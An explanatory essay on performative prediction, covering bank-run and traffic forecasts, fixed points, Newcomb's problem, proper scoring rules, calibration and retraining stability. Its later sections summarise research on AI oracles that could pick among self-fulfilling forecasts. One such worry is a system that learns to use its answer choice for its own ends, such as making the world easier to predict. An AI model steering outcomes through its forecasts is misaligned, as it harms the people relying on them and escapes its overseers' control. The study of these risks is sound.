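# Predictions and advice that change what they predict

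## Predictions that are read by the people they concern

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it is about. The usual example is a bank run. A newspaper publishes a forecast that a bank may soon be unable to pay its depositors. Some depositors who read it withdraw their money as a precaution, which makes the bank more likely to run out of money. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a similar story about a fictitious bank. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, describes Merton's concept as a false belief that becomes true because of how people respond to it.

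A prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine learning research on this subject, contrasts video recommendations with traffic forecasts. When a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it draws drivers there, and the traffic gets heavier. Economists and social scientists met the same problem in the 1950s in forecasts of prices and elections.

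An astronomer forecasting an eclipse only has to get it right. Someone forecasting bank runs also has to ask whether any number would still be right after publication, and which one to publish if several would. If someone pays her for accuracy, she may have reason to publish a number she doesn't believe. If her readers want advice, it isn't obvious what makes advice good when giving it changes the situation.

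### The reaction function and its fixed points

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn the bank story into mathematics. In their version an AI system makes the newspaper's forecast. Write p for the probability of a run that the newspaper announces, and f(p) for the probability that a run then has, once readers have seen p and acted on it. The rule f is the *reaction function*. Their own f is a curve for which several different forecasts would come true, but a straight line with invented numbers is enough to show the idea:

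f(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p

If the newspaper announces 5%, nervous readers push the probability to 9%. If the forecaster foresees this and announces 9% instead, the probability becomes 12.2%, so the corrected forecast is also wrong. If she announces 60%, the probability is 53%, so her forecast is too high. The only forecast that is still correct after it is announced is 25%, because the formula gives 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 at p = 0.25. Such a forecast, for which f(p) = p, is called a *fixed point* of f.

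In the traffic forecast example, let p be the announced probability of a jam and f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p the actual probability once drivers have reacted. The line slopes down because drivers avoid the road when they expect a jam. The chance of a jam is 80% if the forecast rules one out and 20% if it says one is certain. The fixed point, where the announced and actual probabilities match, is 50%.

The value f(0) is the probability of a run after the newspaper has announced that there is no chance of one. The function f does not give the probability of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the relevant distinction in 1954, between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public predictions, which can affect them.

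A fixed point isn't necessarily good to publish. In the bank example, the correct forecast of 25% leaves the bank in much more danger than the incorrect forecast of 5%. Oesterheld and colleagues still use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a reader cannot conclude anything useful from a forecast if p and f(p) can lie far apart. They grant that one might care about more than accuracy. Ideally, a very capable AI forecaster would not consider how it influences the world. If it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

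### Event forecasts, choice forecasts and recommendations

A depositor might read any of three messages in her newspaper, and each calls for different treatment: "There is a 25% chance of a run on this bank", "You will withdraw your savings on Monday", or "Withdraw your savings".

The 25% figure is a forecast of an event that depends on thousands of depositors, so one reader hardly changes the probability of a run. She can treat the figure as information about the world and decide what to do based on it, much as she would with a forecast of rain.

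"You will withdraw your savings on Monday" is a forecast of the reader's own choice, and she can make it false by herself by leaving her money where it is. She might do that out of contrariness, or for a good reason she learned from the forecast. A reaction function still describes the situation, but f(p) is now the probability that she withdraws after reading that she will do so with probability p.

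The recommendation "Withdraw your savings" is neither true nor false, so the test f(p) = p doesn't apply to it, and one has to judge it by how its readers fare. It can still carry information. If the adviser has seen the bank's books, her readers will infer that the books look bad. If every depositor follows the recommendation, it will cause the bank run she wanted to protect them from.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

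How a reader should respond to any of these messages depends on what makes a choice rational. The standard answer is to rank acts by *expected utility*. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. It would be a mistake for her to decide against studying on the grounds that she would be happier with either result if she hadn't studied. Her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, so studying has an expected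 utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

The phrase "if the agent performs the act" is ambiguous, because it can concern what the act causes or what it is evidence for. Studying makes a pass more likely and is also evidence that the student will pass, so she gets the same answer on both readings. In Newcomb's problem, the two readings give different answers. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) is about the essay's influence.

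In the usual form of the problem, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. She knows all of this except what he predicted. This is the big difference from the depositor, who sees the prediction in her newspaper before she chooses. Versions in which the agent also sees the prediction first raise problems of their own.

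| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by how good the news is that one has done it. Nozick put no percentage on the predictor's reliability, so suppose that it is 99% and that utility is proportional to money. News that the agent has taken one box is then nearly conclusive evidence of a million:

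- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under EDT, taking one box has a much higher expected payoff than taking both if the predictor is 99% reliable. The same calculation favours one box for any reliability above 50.05%, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin toss.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what it would cause. The agent's choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, since the predictor finished with it before she arrived. Let m be the probability she gives to the million being there. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000m to her, and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever m is, which matches the gap in each column of the table. An argument of this form misled the student because her studying affected whether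 she passed, but it works here because the agent's choice has no effect on the prediction.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of taking two boxes reply, in the textbook's comparison, that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class isn't what made them rich. Likewise, they argue, the one-boxers' million was already there when they chose, and leaving the other 1,000 dollars behind did nothing to put it there.

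Defenders of taking both boxes also have an argument from advice. Suppose the agent has a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and can signal which choice will pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. So the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and she can follow the advice without waiting for the signal. Because the signal is the same either way, she would learn nothing from it about the box. The depositor's adviser, by contrast, recommends withdrawal only if the books look bad, so the depositor can infer from the recommendation what the adviser saw.

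According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists may accept that a rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor will respond to the disposition. They still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it.

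### Conditioning and intervening

Underneath the dispute are two ways of working out what follows from a supposed fact, and a published forecast needs the same distinction.

*Conditioning* on B means treating B as something one has learned. The probability of A conditional on B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), the share of cases with B in which A also holds. This probability reflects everything that B is evidence for, including B's causes. *Intervening* on B means supposing that something sets B from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as setting it by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. In its example, a cook who sees a low flame on a gas grill can infer that the gas is low. If he pours in kerosene and lights it with a match to get a low flame, the flame is no evidence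 about the gas.

Randomised trials exploit this difference. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take a substance Y have less of a disease X. Perhaps health-conscious people both take Y and exercise, and only the exercise lowers their risk. If experimenters decide who gets Y, the correlation should vanish, because being in the treatment group is no sign of being health-conscious.

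In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on "she takes one box" makes the million very probable, while intervening to make her take one box does not change its probability. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek concluded that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced. On their account, proponents of EDT condition on the act as an ordinary event, while proponents of CDT condition on an action to bring that event about. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* later extended their proposal.

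Schwarz doubts that the translation works. If earlier causes completely determine the agent's choice, as they might for a robot, there may be no separate "intervention" for her to condition on, but she still has a decision to make. He also describes a case in which conditioning on an intervention fails to remove a spurious correlation. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under each hypothesis, her intervention and some outcome are independent, and both have probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The outcome has probability 0.5 overall, but conditional on her intervention it has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis. The correlation remains even though she is certain that neither affects the other.

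Schwarz prefers an older method from the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, in which one lists the hypotheses about whatever the agent cannot influence, holds their probabilities fixed, and averages over them. The calculation with m above used this method.

An intervention is easier to define for a newspaper forecast. Suppose a printer replaces the forecast number with a random one just before printing, and readers take it for the usual forecast. Then f(p) is the probability of a run when the number printed this way is p. Throughout, f describes the result of *setting* the announcement, not of observing it.

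This makes a large difference to the numbers. In an invented example, half of all banks are weak and half are sound. The newspaper prints a high-risk forecast for 90% of the weak banks and 10% of the sound ones, and a low-risk forecast for the rest. A weak bank has a 50% chance of a run after a high-risk forecast and a 30% chance after a low-risk one. For a sound bank, the chances are 12% and 2%.

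| Probability of a run | High-risk forecast | Low-risk forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observing the forecast | 46.2% | 4.8% |
| Setting the forecast | 31% | 16% |

A high-risk forecast itself adds 15 percentage points to the danger. The second row shows this effect because it keeps the mix of weak and strong banks at half and half, whatever the newspaper prints. In the first row, which gives the figures from the newspaper's archive, the gap is 41 points, mostly because the newspaper prints high-risk forecasts about weak banks. Someone who looked only at the archive might attribute the whole gap to the forecast.

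Oesterheld and colleagues deal with background uncertainty in the same way. If the forecaster is unsure of some fact X, they let g(p, X) be the probability of the event given the announcement p and the fact X, and define f(p) as the average of g(p, X) over the possible values of X, with weights that do not change with p. If the forecaster has seen the books and knows that the bank is weak, she has nothing to average over, and her f is 50% after a high-risk forecast and 30% after a low-risk one.

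### Paying for honest forecasts

A *scoring rule* sets a forecaster's payment based on her forecast and what then happened. The obvious rule, paying her whatever probability she gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. If she believes that a run has a 70% chance and says so, she expects to receive 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says instead that a run is certain, she expects 0.7.

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment under which stating one's true probability maximises the expected payment, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less in expectation. The quadratic score is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event that has probability q, a forecaster who announces p can expect

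S(p, q) = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)²

The part in square brackets is the naive payment from the previous example. The squares subtracted at the end make extreme forecasts expensive, by just enough to cancel the temptation to exaggerate. Take q = 0.7 again:

- announcing 0.7: 2 × (0.49 + 0.09) − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.58
- announcing 0.9: 2 × (0.63 + 0.03) − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.50

She loses 0.08 by exaggerating. In general, a forecaster who announces p when the probability is q loses 2(p − q)² compared with announcing q, so the loss is small for small misreports but grows quickly with their size.

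The quadratic score is equivalent to the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train large language models to minimise the negative of this score. Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in the subject because of proposals for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. A proper scoring rule looks like a natural objective for such a system.

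The definition needs the proviso about influence. The comparison between announcing 0.7 and 0.9 held q at 0.7 in both cases. But for the bank with f(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p, a forecaster who raises her announcement from 25% to 60% also raises the probability of a run from 25% to 53%. Her expected score is then S(p, f(p)), and we can't infer which p maximizes it from the fact that the rule is proper.

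## When a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. Many of his contemporaries hoped to forecast it with new statistical methods. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell his argument, any forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome the forecaster was trying to predict. Morgenstern thought this invalidated economic forecasts, and that predictions about society in general had the same defect.

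Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy is the opposite case, and it shows that a forecast isn't wrong just because it influences events. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, he applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. The depositors in his bank story were mistaken, and their belief came true by accident. The story leaves open whether a forecaster who understands how the public reacts can always find a number that will come true.

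### The fixed-point argument of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, concluded that a published price forecast can come true if the reaction function f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year for election forecasts, which can help the leading candidate (a "bandwagon" effect) or the trailing one (an "underdog" effect). All three relied on L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, it implies that every continuous f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

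A picture is enough to prove the one-dimensional case. The picture is a square with the announced probability p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where f(p) = p. At the left edge the forecast is 0, and f(0) can't be less than 0, so the curve of f(p) starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 1, and f(1) can't be more than 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecast of several quantities at once, such as the prices of a hundred goods, has no single diagonal to cross, so the proof needs Brouwer's theorem in full.

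The proof doesn't depend on how strongly people react or in which direction. Even if drivers avoid a road whenever they hear that it will be jammed, there is still one forecast that comes true. This refutes the claim that influence necessarily makes a public forecast wrong. The proof is less help to a working forecaster, because it doesn't specify f or provide a way to find the crossing point, and the curve may cross the diagonal more than once.

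The continuity condition is also harder to meet than the one-dimensional case suggests. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy with uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Finding the forecast by correcting it

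A forecaster who doesn't know f can try announcing a number, observing how often the event happens, and announcing that frequency next. In the traffic example, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p and the fixed point is 50%. If the service announces an 80% chance of a jam, enough drivers stay away to lower the chance to 32%. When it then announces 32%, drivers return and the chance rises to 60.8%. Announcing 60.8% lowers it to 43.5%. The table continues this sequence and adds two others that start at 80%, one for the bank from the previous section, whose fixed point is 25%, and one for f(p) = 1 − p.

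| Announcement | Jam: 0.8 − 0.6p | Bank run: 0.05 + 0.8p | 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 32% | 69% | 20% |
| Third | 60.8% | 60.2% | 80% |
| Fourth | 43.5% | 53.2% | 20% |
| Fifth | 53.9% | 47.5% | 80% |
| Sixth | 47.7% | 43.0% | 20% |

The traffic forecast starts 30 points from its fixed point, and each correction multiplies the distance by 0.6, the size of the slope. After seven corrections it is within one point. The bank forecast approaches its fixed point from one side, and more slowly, because each correction leaves 80% of the distance.

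A slope whose size never exceeds some number k < 1 guarantees this. The outcomes of two forecasts then differ by at most k times the difference between the forecasts. If one forecast is the fixed point, its outcome equals the forecast, so every correction brings the other forecast closer to it. There can't be a second fixed point, since f would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both unchanged. Mathematicians call such a function a *contraction*, and this result is the one-dimensional case of a theorem by Stefan Banach.

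With f(p) = 1 − p, the slope has size exactly 1, and the corrections alternate between 80% and 20% forever, even though 50% is a correct forecast. The forecaster would find it at once if she announced the midpoint between her last forecast and the observed frequency. For any continuous f, she can also search by halving. She announces 50%, and if the event turns out to be more likely than that, some correct forecast lies above 50%, so she tries 75%. Seven trials narrow the range to less than one percentage point. Each trial takes time, though, because to estimate the probability she has to repeat the same forecast on many similar occasions and count how often the event happens.

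### When no number is correct

Continuity fails if somebody acts only when a forecast passes a threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing if the announced probability of a wave of cases exceeds 1/2, and otherwise do nothing. The wave always comes unless they impose distancing, which always prevents it. So f(p), the probability of a wave after a forecast of p, is 1 for every forecast up to and including 1/2, and 0 for every forecast above it. The curve jumps over the diagonal, where f(p) = p, so no forecast is correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij avoid this problem by having the forecaster give a separate forecast for each action the policy makers might take.

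Real institutions use thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff then graduate more often than students just above it. Doctors who treat patients above a certain predicted risk create a similar jump in outcomes.

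There can still be a fixed point if the forecaster does not know exactly where the policy makers' threshold is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. Her f then falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 across that range, and 50% is again a fixed point, in the sense that over many such occasions a wave would follow half of the forecasts of 50%. She would not reach it by simple correction, because the slope is −5. Starting from a forecast of 48%, correction would give 60%, then 0%, and then alternate between 100% and 0%.

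### Perdomo's randomised forecasts

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who doesn't know f can still find valid forecasts, even if f has jumps, provided she may randomise and "valid" means something weaker than f(p) = p.

In Perdomo's setting, the forecaster sees some facts x about a person, such as age and smoking history, and announces a probability p of heart disease. The person and the doctor react. The outcome y is 1 if the disease develops and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability that y is 1 may depend on x and p in any way. The forecast can change y but not x, which was fixed before the forecast was made.

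The standard of validity comes from *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 30% of the occasions when she announces 30%, and likewise for every other number. *Multicalibration* requires this within various groups too, for instance among smokers over 60. To state the requirement in general, one chooses a collection C of test functions c(x, p), each with values between −1 and 1, and requires

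|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C

Here E is the average over people, any randomness in the announcements, and the outcomes that follow them. The difference y − p is the forecast's error, and the test c picks out the cases in which errors should balance. If c equals 1 for smokers over 60 and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires that errors among smokers over 60 nearly cancel. Perdomo calls a forecaster *performatively multicalibrated* if she meets this condition when outcomes react to her forecasts.

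How strict this condition is depends on C. If C contains only the constant function 1, the average forecast only has to match the average outcome. A forecaster in the Covid-19 example could achieve that by alternating between 0 and 1. Her forecasts would average 1/2, and a wave would come half the time, although every forecast would be as wrong as possible. Adding the function c(x, p) = p to C rules this out, because it gives weight 0 to forecasts of 0 and weight 1 to forecasts of 1. Half the forecasts are 1, and each is too high by 1, so the average in the formula is −0.5.

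In that example, the forecaster does better by announcing 50% half the time and 51% the other half. Policy makers do nothing after a 50% forecast and intervene after a 51% forecast, so a wave comes on 50% of occasions, and the average announcement is 50.5%. By changing how often she makes each announcement, she could produce any frequency of waves from 0 to 1. Randomising lets her reach the values that f skips, so f no longer needs to be continuous.

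The tests have to be continuous in p instead. In a test that treats 50% and 51% almost alike, the errors from the two forecasts have opposite signs and nearly cancel, and they cancel more exactly the closer the two forecasts are. A test of only the forecasts of exactly 50% would show that a wave followed every one of them.

#### From an online game to a forecasting rule

Perdomo finds such forecasts in the general case by using algorithms for *online calibration*, a repeated game between a forecaster and an opponent. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule that turns facts into a forecast. The opponent, who knows the rule, then chooses the facts and the outcome, and may try to make the forecast wrong. Since the 1990s researchers have found algorithms that keep the forecaster's total error on every test small compared with the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. A population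 that reacts to forecasts is no harder to forecast than an opponent who can pick any outcome after seeing the forecast, so the same guarantee applies to it.

Perdomo describes one of these algorithms, called K29. For each number p that the forecaster might announce next, it adds up her past errors, weighted by how similar each past case is to the present one in both its facts and its forecast. A positive sum means that she has been forecasting too low in similar cases. If the sum is positive or zero at p = 1, she announces 1. Otherwise, if it is negative or zero at p = 0, she announces 0. In the remaining case, the sum is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere between, and she announces that number. This last step repeats the argument of 1954, but the curve that has to be continuous is now the sum, which the forecaster computes herself using a similarity measure she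 chooses. The public's reactions don't have to be continuous.

After n rounds she has n forecasting rules, one from each round. For each new person, she picks one of them at random and announces its forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, her error on every test in C is then at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√[(log|C| + log(1/δ))/n]

where Regret(n) is the algorithm's bound on its total error over n rounds and |C| is the number of tests. For good algorithms Regret(n) grows like √n, so the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many observations. No method can improve on that rate in general, because even estimating a fixed probability from n observations leaves an error of this order.

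With K29, 100 tests and a million observations, the bound is about 0.021 at 95% confidence. It applies to an average over everyone, so forecasts for a group that makes up 5% of the population could be off by as much as 0.021/0.05, or 42 percentage points. The bound covers the worst case and actual errors may be much smaller, but small groups need far more data than the formula first suggests.

#### What "correct" now means

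Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon counted a forecast as correct if it was a single number that matched the outcome it brought about, whereas Perdomo requires a randomised rule that passes a chosen list of tests. When outcomes are yes-or-no, passing means that none of the corresponding tests could distinguish the real outcomes from coin tosses weighted by the announced probabilities. Even when a rule passes, someone who knows the policy makers' threshold and hears "50%" can be certain that a wave is coming. The standard also suits long runs of similar cases, such as patients or students, better than the single authoritative forecast of the economy that worried Morgenstern.

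Perdomo proves that even a rule that passes every continuous test can be useless for telling outcomes apart. In the construction there are no facts x, and the reaction function is

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

Every forecast is wrong by exactly one percentage point, so no single number is correct. If the forecaster randomises equally between 0.5 and a number slightly above it, the event happens about half the time, as she announced. Moving the two numbers closer together brings her as close as one likes to passing every continuous test. But she has turned the event into a coin toss. The average squared difference between her forecast and the outcome is 0.25, practically the worst result any constant forecast could produce. That is also the variance of a fair coin toss, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

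If she had announced 0 every time, the event would have happened on 1% of occasions, and her average squared error would have been 0.01. That forecast is off by one percentage point, but the outcome is almost certain. The calibrated forecast removes this small error but leaves readers unable to predict whether the event will happen. Calibration doesn't measure this loss because it compares forecasts only with the outcomes they produced.

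### The cost of finding stable predictions

Machine learning developers usually work with a model that has many adjustable numbers, or parameters, and makes forecasts for a whole population. They train it on data, deploy it, and retrain it when people's behaviour has changed. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it gives the same model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace this definition to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and three co-authors that started the field. Stability corresponds to a fixed point but is weaker than correctness, because a stable model only has to be the best of the models the developer can choose from, and all of those may be inaccurate.

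The number ρ = εβ/γ now plays the role of the slope. ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, β how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the parameters, and γ how sharply the training loss rises on either side of its minimum. If ρ < 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to the unique stable model by at most ρ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove this, again using Banach's argument. Convergence can still be slow. With ρ = 0.99, it takes about 230 retrainings to guarantee that the distance falls to a tenth of its initial value.

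Above 1, retraining may cycle, and even an approximately stable model becomes hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. The difficulty begins just above 1, and it begins closer to 1 when the model has to be closer to stable. This is true even if the loss is a simple square and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

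Their proof turns an arbitrary fixed-point problem into a prediction problem. It starts with any continuous function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and a population that responds to a list of forecasts x by producing the outcomes (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is small. The outcomes stay close to the forecasts, so the public's influence looks mild and ρ is only slightly above 1. But the outcomes equal the forecasts only where T(x) = x, so anyone who finds a stable forecast has solved the original problem. A forecaster who announces a single number can avoid this difficulty with search by halving, but that method has no equivalent for long lists.

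Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about hard problems. If a developer learns about the population only by deploying models and retraining them, the number of retrainings needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These results concern the worst populations one could construct, and real ones may be easier. The researchers suspect that the problem is easier in the standard model of people who adjust their data to get past a classifier, but how hard it is to find a stable model in that setting is still an open problem.

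Randomising helps here too. Farina and Perdomo let the developer keep a collection of models and draw one at random for each use. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data it produced. They proved that a developer can reach a nearly stable mixture with any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This works because the algorithm does almost as well as any fixed model on the data it received, and its own models produced those data, which is nearly the definition of a stable mixture. The proof needs no assumption about how people react, and it covers forecasts that change the facts x as well as the outcomes.

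In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster who starts at 0 and always announces the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If she instead announces the average of all outcomes so far, her forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, and they settle around 1/2. Half of them are at the threshold and half just above it, much like the mixture of 50% and 51%.

Each new model takes an organisation time and money, and a large platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore presents a method that limits the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters, where ε is now the permitted shortfall from perfect stability. Tightening ε from 1% to 0.01% about doubles that number, whereas with the no-regret method the number grows as a power of 1/ε.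 If ρ is at most 1, the developer can also average the parameters of the models in the resulting mixture to get a single stable model.

In one of their examples, no mixture is perfectly stable, although some come as close as one likes. The method also requires a convex loss, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. For a loss that curves downwards, they constructed a case in which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4.

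## Choosing among several forecasts that would each come true

The straight-line bank in the first section has only one correct forecast. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues use, depositors react along a curve:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper will be right if it announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. A run is less likely than announced if the newspaper gives a figure between 10% and 60%, and more likely if the figure is between 60% and 90%.

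Suppose the newspaper announces 50% and then keeps correcting its forecast to match what happens. Its next forecasts are 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and it reaches 10.7% after eleven corrections. If it starts at 70%, its next forecasts are 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and it reaches 89.1% after twelve corrections. As in the previous section, nearby forecasts move toward a fixed point if the slope there is below 1, so 10% and 90% are *stable*. Here the slope at 60% is above 1, so nearby forecasts move away from it and it is *unstable*. Every starting point below 60% leads to 10%, and every starting point above 60% leads to 90%.

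| Correct forecast | Slope of f | Nearby forecasts, when corrected | Expected quadratic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.40 | move towards it | 0.82 |
| 60% | 1.23 | move away from it | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.64 | move towards it | 0.82 |

All three forecasts are honest as the first section defines it. The bank has the same books and depositors in each case, so whoever picks the forecast decides whether the bank will probably survive.

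### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

If the newspaper announces a 90% chance of a run at each of a hundred banks like this one, about ninety of them suffer runs. An editor who checks the record will find the forecasts perfectly calibrated and see no reason to change them. If the newspaper had announced 10% each time, its forecasts would have been just as well calibrated, and about eighty more banks would have escaped a run.

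King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that predictions that make themselves true are troubling, apart from any harm they do, because they produce no error signal. Nobody notices the mistakes behind them, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the result. Their main example is a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers gave pupils an ordinary intelligence test and told teachers it could detect children who were about to "bloom". They then picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and gave the teachers their names. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more IQ points than their classmates. Later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of such effects, but the argument doesn't depend on their size. A different random list might have come true just as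 well, and the teachers could not have discovered from the results that the names meant nothing.

### Rules for picking one forecast

The newspaper could publish whichever forecast its procedure reaches from its starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several training procedures that work this way, including repeated correction. They think an AI system that used such a procedure could be safer, because it would reach an honest forecast without having selected it for any purpose. But the outcome would then depend on a detail unrelated to the depositors' interests. With this bank, starting at 59% leads to a probable rescue, and starting at 61% leads to a probable run. The result of the halving search from the previous section also depends on where it starts. It finds 10% if the first trial is 50%, and 90% if the first trial is 70%.

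Another rule is to announce whichever correct forecast is best for the people affected, but someone has to decide whose interests count. For most depositors, the best forecast is clearly 10%. If the bank is insolvent, though, an early run might stop it from taking in more people's savings, and a trader who has bet against the bank's shares would prefer 90%. A forecaster who chooses on this basis is influencing the event as well as predicting it.

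A forecaster might instead prefer the outcome that is easiest to predict. The last column of the table gives the expected quadratic score for each correct forecast, which is p² + (1 − p)². This rule eliminates 60%, but it leaves a tie between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. If depositors were slightly more nervous and the highest fixed point were 92%, its score would be 0.85 and the rule would favour the run. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the preference for extremes is general: under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point of a yes-or-no forecast is either the lowest or the highest. (A forecaster who maximised the quadratic score without restricting herself to fixed points would go further and announce that a run on this bank is certain.)

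The newspaper could also refuse to choose. If it prints nothing, the chance of a run is whatever it would be without a forecast, which could be higher or lower than 10%. Readers who are used to a weekly figure may take its absence as bad news. If it prints all three numbers, depositors will react to the list, and their reaction might produce a 40% chance of a run. All three numbers would then be wrong, even though each would have been correct if printed alone.

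### Heitzig's set-valued oracle

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, works out what it would take for a set of probabilities to be correct. He doesn't object to forecasts that influence events, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. But he worries that if an AI oracle has several correct answers and some rule for picking one, a capable system could learn to use that rule for its own ends, such as making the world easier to predict. He therefore wants to ask a question that leaves the system no choice between answers.

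In Heitzig's scheme, the oracle reports a set C of probabilities, and f(C) is the probability of the event once people have seen C. The oracle can also report the empty set, which Heitzig reads as a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the *baseline*, the probability when people get no information.

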